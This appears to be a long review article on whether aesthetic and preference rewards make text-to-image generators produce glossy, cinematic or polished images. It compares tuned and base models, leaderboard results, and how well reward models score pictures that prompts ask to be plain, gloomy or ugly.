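The model made 86% of its total gain in beauty score by copying human prompts, reaching 6.15 before reinforcement learning with the aesthetic reward. Reinforcement learning mattered more for captions of everyday photographs, where it raised the improvement in reward from 0.28 to 0.48. The model copied wording that people had found to make images more beautiful, and the reward then taught it to use that wording on subjects where people mostly hadn't.

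### Prompt expanders now

Later systems kept the same basic approach. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) still uses the LAION predictor as part of its reward, and *PRISM* (2026) trains a prompt rewriter on scores for aesthetic quality, human preference and meaning.

A prompt expander can also add glamour without any score. *Progressive Prompt Detailing for Improved Alignment in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) instructs a language model to enrich a prompt, and suggests "soft golden hour light" and "dramatic chiaroscuro" as possible additions. The instructions also say that additions should suit the subject, so the model might not add such lighting to a flood. This is a more genuine alternative to the reward explanation than any beauty filter, because a person wrote the golden light into the instructions.

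Krea 2, a current system, uses a reward to train the expander that lengthens users' prompts. Lee and colleagues started with long, accurate captions and had a language model write the short, vague prompt a user might have typed for each. They trained the expander to turn the short prompts into the long captions, with extra examples of artistic imagery and a slight push toward photographic wording where a prompt called for realism. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the expander for the quality of the finished images, with separate checks that the new wording stayed faithful to the request.

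The developers added a reward for variety among the images made from one prompt, to keep the expander from settling into one house style. They measured variety with DINOv3, a model that turns images into sets of numbers that can be compared. When they tried phasing the reward out during training, variety quickly collapsed, so they kept it on throughout.

Krea hasn't described the house style, so calling it glamorous is a guess, though a reasonable one given that image quality was driving it. A reward for variety also doesn't reward plainness. Four pictures of a nurse, each in a different dramatic light, could satisfy it as well as a set that included a drab corridor.

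Prompt expanders also make it harder to tell which part of the system glamorized the subject. If a user types "a nurse" and the expander adds golden light to the prompt, a generator that renders the light is following its prompt. A test that feeds prompts straight to the generator would miss the expander's effect. The user still gets a glamorized image, and if the expander learned to add golden light from an aesthetic score, the score is still the cause.

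### Guidance, noise and second-hand gloss

Some causes of the glamour are technical. Most generators can use classifier-free guidance, which compares the network's prediction with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Strong guidance often produces harsh contrast and oversaturated colour. Lee and colleagues ran Krea 2's reinforcement learning with guidance off and found that unguided pictures soon looked much more like guided ones. Part of what reward tuning adds may therefore be an effect that users already got from guidance. A fair comparison of base and tuned models must use the same guidance setting for both.

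Fixing a defect in training can also make images more saturated. Li, Kamko and colleagues (2024), in *Playground v2.5*, noted that the open generator SDXL couldn't make a purely black or white image and tended toward muted colour. They blamed the way its training added noise, which never quite hid the original picture. Changing the noise schedule gave their own model vivid colour and strong contrast without any reward.

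Synthetic training images are harder to classify. Lee and colleagues exclude them because even a small share biases the output. But many AI-made images online presumably come from reward-tuned generators, in which case their gloss comes indirectly from an aesthetic reward. Playground's developers similarly tracked progress with a benchmark that measured how closely their model's output resembled 30,000 Midjourney images, which they had selected partly by aesthetic score.

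### The case for a polished default

Makers of image generators argue that when a prompt leaves a choice open, the generator should choose what most people like. The prompt "a nurse" doesn't specify the lighting, for example, but every picture needs some. A flat, badly framed snapshot is also a style, and few people would choose it. The makers can cite many votes as evidence of what people prefer.

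An early example is Meta's image generator Emu. Dai, Hou and colleagues (*Emu*, 2023) pretrained it on 1.1 billion images, then fine-tuned it on 2,000 exceptionally attractive ones. Software narrowed billions of candidates to 200,000, using an aesthetic score and signals such as the number of likes, and people chose the final 2,000 from those. Their instructions were to look for dynamic lighting, vibrant colour and strong contrast, and to avoid dim light and unflattering angles. Five annotators per comparison judged the fine-tuned model's images more visually appealing than the pretrained model's 82.9% of the time on a standard set of prompts, and 91.2% of the time on prompts based on real use.

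Those are large margins, and no reward model tuned the generator, so Emu also supports the view that chosen images alone can produce the look. But it is incomplete evidence of what users want, because the annotators who judged appeal didn't see the captions and so couldn't mark a picture down for lighting that was wrong for the requested subject. Other annotators saw the captions and judged only how well each image matched. They preferred Emu 36.7% and 47.9% of the time on the two sets, which was still more often than they preferred the pretrained model, but with many more ties than for appeal.

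Playground's study comes closer to real use, because Li and colleagues showed pairs of images, with the prompt, to users inside the company's own product. They reported that people favored Playground v2.5 over SDXL 4.8 times as often as the reverse. At least seven users saw each pair, and a model needed a two-vote margin to win. That rule makes a modest preference look much stronger. If each of seven voters has a 61% chance of choosing the Playground image, the model wins about five pairs for every one it loses. Many of the prompts printed in the paper also contain phrases like "trending on artstation", so some of these users had asked for polish.

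Model makers still cite votes as evidence that their models have improved. In August 2026, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) presented the new model's place on a public leaderboard as a step up in quality. It listed "more polished" commercial and photorealistic images, and better results for cinematic uses, among the things users care about most. The same list included better text rendering and portraits, so the ranking can't show how much the polish contributed.

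A different leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, allows a more telling comparison. In late September 2026, FLUX.1 Krea, the model that Krea built to avoid the AI look, had a rating of 844. FLUX.1 [dev], the standard version from Black Forest Labs, had 841. The margins of error are 9 and 7 points, so this is a tie. Voters neither penalized nor rewarded Krea for removing the gloss. The two models differ in other ways, and a tie could hide two groups with opposite tastes, but the result is still evidence against the idea that the public insists on gloss. Leaderboards also have their own biases, including one toward attractive faces, which researchers have simulated.

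### What people are choosing when they choose

A vote records which picture won, but not why. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson tried to find the reasons in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, a study from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images from 14 open models. For each pair, they gave an overall verdict and separate verdicts on aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition, style, and whether the requested objects were present.

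Aesthetics correlated strongly with the overall verdict, as did the other attributes except the presence of the requested objects, which correlated only weakly. AI researchers may have unusual taste, so the study compared their judgments with other people's. Its overall ranking of models agreed closely with a much larger public ranking (a correlation of 0.87), and college students who rated some of the same pairs mostly agreed with the researchers.

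This partly supports the makers. People do care how a picture looks, apparently more than whether it includes every object. But one person gave all seven ratings for a pair, and someone who likes a picture overall may rate it higher on everything. The weak result for objects could also arise if both models usually drew the right ones, since raters would then see little difference. And "aesthetics" in this study doesn't separate golden light from clean composition or pleasant colour, so someone who prefers the better-looking of two pictures of a nurse doesn't necessarily want the nurse to look glamorous.

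The study also compared people's overall verdicts with automatic scores. PickScore matched them best, with a correlation of only 0.50. So even if people want polish, a generator tuned on a score like this is tuned on a rough approximation of their taste, and may add more polish than they want.

### A default has to give way

Guo and colleagues dispute one argument for a pleasing default, that the gloomy or blurred pictures that tuning suppresses are technical failures nobody would miss. They reply that, of the qualities they tested, only a lack of clarity could count as a technical flaw, and photographers often blur pictures on purpose to show motion or feeling. They also compare image generators to tools like Photoshop, which people use to carry out their own intentions. They therefore hold that a default must give way on request. Experiments can test whether current generators meet this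 condition.

The condition is good, but it only protects people who know what to ask for. Someone who requests a picture of a street after an earthquake may not realize that the warm light is a default, and so won't think to turn it off.

Leaderboards can't show whether the condition holds either. Suppose two models are otherwise equally good, and 2% of prompts ask for something plain or ugly. If one model ignores those requests and loses all of those contests, its overall win rate drops from 50% to 49%. That lowers its rating by about 7 Elo points, which is within the margin of error for most models on the list.

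## Does training on the reward make pictures more cinematic?

Reward training often makes a generator's pictures glossier, more saturated or more ornate. The best evidence comes from comparing a generator with a reward-tuned copy of itself, because both have the same pretraining and researchers can give them the same prompts. The look depends on the reward. In one study, the same generator drifted toward harsh colour under one reward and toward gloom under another. Researchers described the result as cinematic in only one of these experiments, and none of them measured heroic styling.

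### One generator, several rewards

Hong and colleagues trained copies of Janus-Pro, a generator from DeepSeek, on different rewards. They used the preference model HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, and a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. They also trained a copy on HPS and the detector together.

As the HPS run went on, the HPS and LAION aesthetic scores rose, while the detector and prompt-matching scores fell. The pictures gained vivid backgrounds and striking colours, then became over-saturated, with misplaced or badly drawn objects. The run's scores started to collapse soon after step 1,200 of a planned 3,000 or so. Training on the detector or the matching model produced simpler scenes built around the requested objects, with lower LAION scores. This contrast is good evidence that the vivid colour came from the preference score rather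 than from reinforcement learning in general. Adding the detector to HPS didn't remove the saturation.

Hong and colleagues then tested the models on WISE, a set of prompts that require some knowledge of the world, such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival". OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the pictures. The table gives results for the one-billion-parameter and seven-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro.

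| Reward used in training | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Prompt matching | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

In the small model, HPS training raised realism along with aesthetics, which seems at odds with the over-saturated pictures. But a realism score in a test like this depends both on whether a picture is rendered well enough to be believable and on whether it looks unstyled. The small base model's pictures were so poor that almost any training made them more believable. Training on prompt matching, which doesn't reward beauty, raised realism more than HPS did and raised aesthetics by more than half as much. GPT-4o may also have given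 prettier pictures higher marks for realism. So HPS may still have added styling to the small model's pictures, as long as the styling lowered realism by less than the rest of the training raised it.

The larger model was better to begin with, and training it on HPS lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 while raising aesthetics by 0.100, as expected if the reward adds gloss to pictures that were already competent. Training on prompt matching raised both scores slightly, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce realism. The detector alone also reduced realism, but combining it with HPS gave the highest aesthetic score in the table and slightly more realism than the base model. Visible defects probably caused some of the loss under HPS, since adding a penalty for them (ArtifactReward) raised realism to 0.661.

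The evidence on prompt accuracy is also mixed. The detector and matching scores fell during HPS training, but WISE's measure of consistency with the prompt rose from 0.242 to 0.296 in the small model. In the large model, it fell from 0.434 to 0.416.

### FLUX and the human raters

Janus-Pro is a fairly weak generator. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger one, FLUX.1 [dev], and human raters instead of GPT-4o. The researchers trained copies of FLUX.1 [dev] by several methods, always with the preference model HPSv2.1 as the reward. Ten trained annotators and three experts then evaluated pictures for 500 prompts. The table shows the percentage of ratings that were "excellent", next to the score from an automatic aesthetic predictor.

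| Training method | Realism excellent | Aesthetics excellent | Automatic aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.87 |
| ReFL | 5.5% | 6.6% | 5.90 |
| DRaFT-LV | 8.3% | 9.7% | 5.73 |
| DanceGRPO | 5.3% | 8.5% | 6.02 |
| Direct-Align | 5.9% | 8.7% | 6.03 |
| SRPO | 38.9% | 40.5% | 6.19 |

ReFL, DanceGRPO and Direct-Align all raised the automatic score but lowered human ratings of both attractiveness and realism. DanceGRPO, which applies GRPO to image generators, often produced excessive gloss and bright outlines around objects. The lower attractiveness ratings weaken the argument that tuned models are glossy because people want gloss. However, the differences are a few percentage points, and DRaFT-LV made almost no difference to the human ratings. Most of the 500 prompts also asked for animation, concept art or paintings, so "realism" here must partly mean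 freedom from defects.

The last row shows SRPO, Shen and colleagues' own method. It uses the same preference model as Direct-Align and a similar training procedure, but scores each picture twice, once with desirable words such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with undesirable words added. The generator is rewarded for the difference, so any bonus a picture would get regardless of the prompt cancels out. The improvement over Direct-Align suggests that much of the gloss came from such a bonus, as the golden-light calculation assumed. But SRPO also rewards realism directly, and the results don't separate the two effects.

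The timing of the reward matters too. Early denoising steps determine a picture's layout, and late ones refine its texture and colour. Using PickScore as the reward, Shen and colleagues trained one copy of FLUX on only the earliest, noisiest quarter of the process, one on only the last, cleanest quarter, and one on all of it. Annotators checked the pictures for oversaturation, excessive smoothness and lack of detail, and found the most faults when training covered only the late steps. ReFL applies its reward near the end, so it has much more influence over texture and colour than over layout.

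Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained FLUX.1 [dev] with the same method each time, changing only the reward. Training on HPSv2 made its images over-saturated, while training on UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that scores images, pushed them toward what they call an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2 also made the model worse at producing the visual styles that prompts requested, lowering its score from 83.9 to 75.2 out of 100, while UnifiedReward raised it to 86.1.

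The automatic aesthetic score rose from 6.13 to 6.20 with HPSv2 and to 6.31 with UnifiedReward, so it doesn't distinguish garish pictures from gloomy ones. It rose further, to 6.52, with a reward Wang and colleagues designed to compare pairs of images, which they say kept FLUX's original look. Researchers who rely on this score alone could therefore see glamorization where there is little, or miss a change in style.

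These runs suggest that reward training teaches a generator more than what people like. Shen and colleagues report a different colour bias for each popular score, with HPSv2 favoring reddish tones, PickScore purple images, and ImageReward overexposed ones. The people who rated images for PickScore probably had no general preference for purple. All these scores may well reflect a mild shared taste for attractive light, but training also amplifies each reward model's own quirks, and the two are difficult to separate in the finished pictures.

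### Cinematic drift in a 2026 model

The closest study to this question is *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), from the company behind the Arena leaderboard. Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained a preference model on about 5 million votes from the site and used it to tune FLUX.2 [dev], a newer generator. When they used this score alone, the pictures drifted toward "generic embellishment" and sometimes left out things requested in the prompt. An AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, preferred the tuned model to the base model 50.7% of the time, so by this measure the training produced almost no overall improvement. For Ideogram 4, another strong generator, the figure was 26.6%.

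Ban and colleagues then added rewards for following the prompt, including the requested style, and for leaving out extras when the prompt was strict. They audited 205 failures of the best model from this stage and found two recurring problems. The model produced garbled or unwanted text, and it drifted from requested styles to "cinematic photorealism". For example, when a prompt asked for a picture in the style of Elsa Beskow, the Swedish children's illustrator, the base model produced a storybook illustration, while the tuned model produced something closer to a photograph.

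This is the most direct evidence that reward training can make pictures cinematic, and it comes from a current model trained on a very large set of votes. The drift persisted even with a reward that checked for the requested style. Ban and colleagues had also slightly varied the images' brightness, contrast and saturation while training the preference model, to make it less sensitive to them. But an audit of failures can't show how often the drift happened across all pictures. Ban and colleagues saw no clear reward hacking in Ideogram 4 after similar training, so the effect may depend on the generator. Their training prompts also excluded short, vague requests, which leave the most room for unrequested styling.

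People still preferred the tuned FLUX.2 to the base model despite the drift. Its Arena rating rose from 1133 to 1190, which corresponds to winning about 58% of direct comparisons with the base model. Most prompts presumably don't ask for storybook illustrations, so a model can gain more from polish on other prompts than it loses on those.

### Drift without an aesthetic reward

Similar changes have appeared since the first experiments of this kind. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to score higher on the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, using prompts that named 45 common animals. The base model made naturalistic pictures, and the tuned model made artistic drawings. The highest-rated images in the predictor's training data were mostly artworks, so an artistic style would be likely to raise the score. The style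 also spread to animals and household objects that weren't in the training prompts. These results are mainly of historical interest, partly because *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) reports that the original aesthetic reward had a bug.

Black and colleagues also trained the generator to match prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", with no reward for beauty. Nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons or artworks. The researchers suggest that the base model's training data mostly showed such scenes as illustrations, or that the vision-language model doing the scoring could recognize simple drawings more easily. Rewarding small file sizes made the generator remove backgrounds and smooth the rest. That reward has nothing to do with taste, but it produced the smooth surfaces and empty backgrounds that Krea complained about as part of the AI look.

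Two more recent papers also cast doubt on the idea that training always makes pictures more cinematic. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that late in training, at step 780, pictures drifted toward animation and gained people the prompt hadn't mentioned. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) used a reward built on the image model DINO and found richer colour saturation and more appealing pictures. That reward isn't an aesthetic score, though its reference images may have been attractive.

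The second of those papers presents saturated colour as an improvement. So does *Diffusion-RPO* (2024), which lists better lighting and vivid colours among the benefits of preference training. Hong and colleagues describe a stronger version of the same change as reward hacking. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, calls over-stylization the typical result of hacking an aesthetic reward, but it bases this on Hong and colleagues' experiments, so it isn't independent confirmation. Researchers seem to agree more on the direction of the change than on when it becomes a fault.

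Optimizing toward a reward can also make pictures less realistic without changing the generator's weights. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) note in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* that optimizing the starting noise toward a reward often has this effect. They counter it by keeping that noise statistically close to ordinary random noise.

The evidence for video doesn't show that training on the reward makes pictures more cinematic. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, compared the video generator Wan2.1 before and after GRPO training with VideoAlign, which scores visual quality, motion and match to the prompt. The aesthetic score fell from 60.9 to 59.0 out of 100. Optimizing too hard for motion could produce flicker and camera shake, which raised the motion score but spoiled the picture. When they trained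 a larger version of Wan2.1 with their own method, the aesthetic score rose slightly with VideoAlign as the reward and fell from 65.3 to 60.7 with a general vision-language model as the reward. None of these rewards measured beauty alone, so this is a weak test of what an aesthetic reward would do to video.

### The finding that scores punish rich pictures

*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, at the computer-vision conference ICCV 2025) seems to reach the opposite result. It argues that reward models based on CLIP and the similar model BLIP give unfairly low scores to detailed, beautiful pictures. If so, training on these scores should make pictures plainer.

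One study scored pictures that several generators made from users' short prompts and from longer versions written by a language model. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the longer prompts raised the LAION aesthetic score from 6.56 to 6.78. They lowered CLIP's matching score from 0.340 to 0.326, BLIP's from 0.831 to 0.757, and ImageReward's from 0.955 to 0.914.

Ba and colleagues explain this with a rough formula from information theory. Suppose a picture contains some information that its prompt also contains, plus extra information about things like texture and atmosphere. CLIP's score then behaves approximately like

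shared information / √(information in the prompt × total information in the picture)

If a prompt has 4 units of information, a plain picture that shares 3 of them and contains 9 in total scores 3/√(4 × 9) = 0.50. A richer picture that shares 3.5 and contains 16 in total scores 3.5/√(4 × 16) = 0.44. The richer picture shows more of what the user asked for but scores lower because its extra detail increases the denominator. CLIP doesn't calculate these quantities, so the formula is an analogy, but it fits what happened when Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP's score alone. Training collapsed, the aesthetic score fell from 6.29 to 5.18, and a measure of detail based on JPEG file size fell from 313 to 280.

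A score can penalize detail and still favor polish, because polish doesn't require much detail. For the prompt "a nurse", one picture might show smooth skin, warm light and a blurred background, while another shows a crowded ward with creased sheets, tangled cables and a noticeboard. The first is glossier and contains fewer things that the prompt didn't mention. A matching score could rank it higher for its simplicity, and a preference model trained on top of CLIP could add a bonus for the light. Shen and colleagues likewise describe existing reward models as favoring smooth images with little detail.

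For the preference models that developers use most, the penalty is also very small. HPS fell from 0.277 to 0.276 for the richer pictures, and PickScore from 22.034 to 22.012. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the higher-scoring picture in a pair with that PickScore gap has a 50.5% chance of being preferred. When Ba and colleagues trained the generator on PickScore, its average PickScore rose by 0.685, about 30 times that gap. The aesthetic score rose to 6.92, above the 6.78 reached with longer prompts. The pictures gained detail, but their colours and styles were distorted. Training on HPS v2 or ImageReward barely changed the aesthetic score.

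A separate test compared newly made, detailed pictures with ordinary pictures that users had liked. PickScore ranked the detailed picture higher 75% of the time, and HPS v2 did so 72% of the time. The detailed pictures came from better generators, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of detail, but the results are hard to reconcile with a strong penalty for it. The evidence for the paradox is convincing for plain matching scores but weak for PickScore and HPS. The paradox therefore doesn't overturn the finding that preference training adds polish, but it suggests that the polish can come with either more detail or less.

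Ba and colleagues' own aesthetic reward doesn't use the prompt and gives high scores to detailed pictures. Annotators preferred the generator trained on it to the base model 71% of the time. So people seem to like rich detail, and a reward can be designed to encourage it, but a detailed picture isn't necessarily glamorous.

### What the experiments did not measure

Most of this evidence concerns light and colour, which researchers often judged by eye. Hong and colleagues, for example, identified over-saturation by inspecting pictures. There is better numerical evidence for detail, from Ba and colleagues' file-size measure and Shen and colleagues' annotators. "Aesthetics" and "realism" scores combine many qualities, and none of these experiments separated mood or facial beauty from the rest.

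None of them measured heroic poses, low camera angles or epic scale either. Annotators could check for these fairly easily by marking camera height, or whether a figure stands alone against the sky, in matched pictures from the base and tuned models. Shen and colleagues' results on timing give some reason to expect a weaker effect here than on colour, at least for methods such as ReFL that act late in denoising, when pose and viewpoint are already settled. GRPO can also train the early steps, so it could change pose and viewpoint, but whether it makes them more heroic is still a guess.

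## Does the styling give way when the prompt asks for something plain, ugly or sad?

Some generators drop the styling when asked, but others usually keep it. Google's Nano Banana readily makes ugly pictures, while DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1 [dev] that ByteDance tuned on a preference score, usually still makes attractive ones. Nearly all the evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who accept attractive images as a default only if the generator drops that style on explicit request. They tested generators with anti-aesthetic prompts, which ask for things raters usually dislike, such as blur, gloom or a sad face.

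### Three hundred requests for bad pictures

The researchers started with 300 captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. For each caption, they randomly picked two to four aspects of a picture, such as lighting, clarity, colour or emotion. They took descriptions of a bad example of each aspect from the rating guidelines of VisionReward, a dataset of detailed picture ratings. They then had Qwen3-VL-235B, a large vision-language model from Alibaba, work those descriptions into the caption. For example, *aas benchmark 2*, an earlier release of the team's data, includes a caption about two vintage airplanes parked in the grass. In the rewritten version, the planes are "tiny, blurred, and shoved to the far edge".

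Each of ten generators made one picture from the ordinary caption and one from the anti-aesthetic prompt. Qwen then chose the picture that fit the anti-aesthetic prompt better, or called a tie. A generator succeeded if Qwen chose the picture made from that prompt. This is a lenient test, because a picture only has to be slightly blurrier or gloomier than the other one to pass.

Guo and colleagues checked Qwen's choices against those of 18 people on 40 cases. Agreement reached a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. When a tie counted as a failure, as it did for the generators, Qwen and the people agreed 85% of the time. The check left out pictures that might upset the participants, so it supports Qwen's verdicts on sad or frightening scenes less strongly.

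The prompts are a stress test and don't resemble what most users type. One describes a bathroom with "no light or shadow", which no camera could produce. Every prompt deliberately combines several faults, so none asks for just an ordinary picture, such as a nurse under strip lights. A generator might fail on many of these prompts and still follow a simple request for flat lighting.

### What the generators made

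When the prompt asked DanceFlux for anti-aesthetic qualities such as blur and gloom, the resulting picture matched that prompt no better than the ordinary picture did about 64% of the time. Its base model, FLUX.1 [dev], produced a better match significantly more often (p < 10⁻¹⁰). Qwen's errors make the 64% figure uncertain, but they probably don't explain the gap between the models, since Qwen judged both.

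The table gives each generator's average HPSv3 score for the two kinds of picture. The researchers scored both kinds against the ordinary caption, so a low score mostly means a picture looks less polished. The figures for ordinary pictures were calculated from the published averages and differences.

| Generator | What its later training aimed at | Ordinary picture | Anti-aesthetic picture |
|---|---|---|---|
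| FLUX.1 [dev] | Base model for the next two | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP's matching score | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | Krea's own taste, from a rawer model | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| SDXL | Comparison for Playground | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Playground v2.5 | Aesthetic quality | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| SD3.5 Medium | Base model for the next two | 11.7 | 6.5 |
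| SD3.5 Medium, GenEval | Following prompts about objects | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| SD3.5 Medium, PickScore | PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | Not public | 12.1 | 2.7 |

When asked for ugly images, DanceFlux produced pictures that scored higher than FLUX.1 [dev]'s ordinary ones. Nano Banana's ordinary pictures were about as polished as FLUX.1 [dev]'s, but its score fell by more than nine points when the prompt asked for ugliness. A model can therefore produce polished images by default and still give users control, at least in a commercial system. Google hasn't published Nano Banana's training recipe, so outsiders can't tell whether an aesthetic reward played a part.

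The two tuned copies of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium are more informative. Training on GenEval, a benchmark for drawing the right objects, left the scores almost unchanged, so reinforcement learning doesn't by itself make a generator resist ugliness. Training on PickScore made both kinds of picture more polished, but it did not significantly lower the success rate (p = 0.57). This was a one-sided test for a lower rate, so a p-value near 0.5 means the two rates were about equal.

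The PickScore model therefore made glossier pictures by default, and users could still reduce the gloss, but by less than with the base model. Its anti-aesthetic pictures scored 2.8 points below its ordinary ones, compared with 5.2 points for the base model. They scored 10.7, almost as high as the base model's ordinary pictures. The lenient success rate doesn't measure this loss. Someone who asked for a grimy street might get one grimier than the model's usual streets but still fairly attractive. Stronger wording might reduce the gloss more, but Guo and colleagues used only one wording per caption.

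FLUX.1 Krea responded more than any other model in the FLUX family. It was trained from a raw model, whereas FLUX.1 [dev] had probably already gone through aesthetic tuning. Krea's better result could come from that difference or from its narrower aesthetic. Guo and colleagues mention both explanations, but the experiment can't separate them. Playground's success rate was significantly lower than SDXL's, but its developers changed other things besides the aesthetic training, including the noise schedule, so comparing the two is also a poor way to judge what a reward does.

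HPSv3 is an awkward measure here because it gives broken pictures low scores too. In *aas benchmark 2*, Nano Banana responded to a prompt about a boy swinging a bat with a solid blue rectangle. The rectangle scored −10.2, and the data appear to mark it as the better match for the anti-aesthetic prompt. Guo and colleagues therefore also used a small Qwen model, which they trained on VisionReward's ratings to score each aspect separately. It also rated the pictures from DanceFlux, Playground and the PickScore model as more polished than those from their comparison models. But its training ratings came from the same scheme that supplied the wording of the prompts. It can detect a move away from conventional taste, but not whether the picture is a good version of what the user wanted.

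Requests for unflattering pictures sometimes work. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues had 60 social media users rate 1,200 generated images. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, pictures of women matched their prompts best when they were made from negative descriptions.

### Which picture the reward models score higher

A generator trained on a reward learns to make whatever scores well, so it matters whether the reward model gives a high score to an ugly picture that matches its prompt. Guo and colleagues gave each reward model the anti-aesthetic prompt and both pictures, and recorded which scored higher. They counted Qwen's choice as the right answer and dropped the ties. For comparison, they also tested CLIP and BLIP, the plain image-text matching models on which several of the preference models are built.

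| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 0.381 | 0.385 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.565 | 0.534 |
| MPS | 0.706 | 0.580 |
| ImageReward | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| HPS (the original version) | 0.835 | 0.650 |
| PickScore | 0.851 | 0.713 |
| CLIP | 0.913 | 0.810 |
| BLIP | 0.965 | 0.888 |

HPSv3 did worse than a coin toss. The other accuracy figures look better than they are, because the anti-aesthetic picture was usually the right answer. The paper also reports F1 scores, which make it possible to work out how often:

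F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + errors)

Here, hits is the share of pairs in which a model correctly chose the anti-aesthetic picture, and errors is the share it got wrong. CLIP had an error rate of 0.087 and an F1 of 0.954, so its hits come to 0.90. The anti-aesthetic picture must therefore have been the correct choice in at least 90% of pairs, and ImageReward's figures imply that it was correct in at most about 93%. A program that always chose the anti-aesthetic picture would have an accuracy of 0.90 to 0.93, higher than that of every preference model in the table.

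AUROC is fairer than accuracy when one answer is so common. It is the probability that a model leans more strongly toward the anti-aesthetic picture in a pair where that picture is right than in a pair where it is wrong. The program that always gives the same answer gets 0.5, as does random guessing. On this measure, HPSv2.1 and MPS are barely better than guessing, and PickScore and ImageReward are moderately good. CLIP, whose accuracy was no better than the program's, distinguishes the two kinds of pair fairly well.

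AUROC can't detect a constant penalty on ugly pictures, though. Suppose a reward model interpreted every prompt correctly but took 20 points off any ugly picture. Its AUROC would still be perfect, because a constant deduction doesn't change the order of the pairs. But the model would score the wrong picture higher almost every time, and a generator trained on it would learn from those wrong choices. Accuracy does capture this problem, so both figures are needed.

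HPSv3 fails on both. An AUROC below 0.5 means its scores tended to favor the anti-aesthetic picture less when that picture was the right answer than when it wasn't. This probably happened because in most of the exceptions the generator had failed, and both pictures looked polished. When a generator did produce a murky, blurred picture, HPSv3 gave it a lower score.

BLIP's 0.965 and its F1 of 0.972 together imply a different mix of right answers from the rest of the table, so one of the numbers may be a misprint or come from other pairs. BLIP's AUROC and CLIP's results still support the main point that fairly simple models can interpret these prompts. There is also some outside support for Qwen's answers, since GPT-5-Chat's matched them 85% of the time, even though the researchers counted its ties as votes for the ordinary picture.

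One pair from *aas benchmark 2* shows how the deduction works. The ordinary caption describes a person throwing a frisbee on a field, and the rewritten prompt adds "a gray, oppressive sky" and a feeling of loneliness. These are HPSv3's scores for Nano Banana's two pictures:

| | Scored against the ordinary caption | Scored against the gloomy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 11.2 | 12.6 |
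| Gloomy picture | −2.5 | 7.4 |

HPSv3's scores do depend on the prompt. When the prompt asked for gloom, the gloomy picture's score rose by nearly ten points, and the ordinary picture's lead shrank from 13.7 to 5.2. But the ordinary picture's score also rose slightly, even though the prompt asked for something else. HPSv2 also scored the ordinary picture higher, while ImageReward scored the gloomy one much higher (1.50 against −0.31). In the first 16 pairs of the release, all by Nano Banana, HPSv3 gave the requested picture the higher score only twice, and ImageReward did so seven times. One of the 16 pairs includes the blue rectangle, which should have scored lower.

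### Why the two tuned models might differ

Differences in reward accuracy may explain why DanceFlux stopped responding to requests for ugliness and the PickScore model did not. HPSv2.1, the preference score used to train DanceFlux, ranked the requested picture higher in only 57% of pairs, compared with 85% for PickScore. Training on a reward that usually scores the requested picture higher can make the generator's default style glossier without teaching it to ignore the prompt. The accuracy gap is also consistent with the raters' instructions, which put beauty ahead of matching the prompt for HPSv2 but not for PickScore.

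This is only one comparison, and the two models also differ in their starting generator and training method. DanceFlux may have moved further from its base. Its training also included CLIP's matching score, which is good at recognizing these requests, but that evidently wasn't enough. Still, the results undermine any general claim that aesthetic tuning prevents users from getting anything but pretty pictures. They better fit the narrower claim that a reward can do this when it often scores a pretty picture above the requested one.

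### Sad, angry and frightened faces

In the main experiment, emotion varied along with blur, colour and composition. To isolate emotion, Guo and colleagues had Nano Banana generate a happy picture and then edit it into sad, angry and fearful versions, with everything else meant to stay the same. They then gave a reward model a prompt describing one of the negative emotions and checked whether it scored the matching version above the happy one.

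When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the angry version higher only 19% of the time. The rate was 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP's rates were 96% for anger, 79% for fear and 95% for sadness. On the team's conference poster, one face has an HPSv3 score of 14.6 when happy, 12.8 when sad, 11.4 when angry and 10.6 when afraid.

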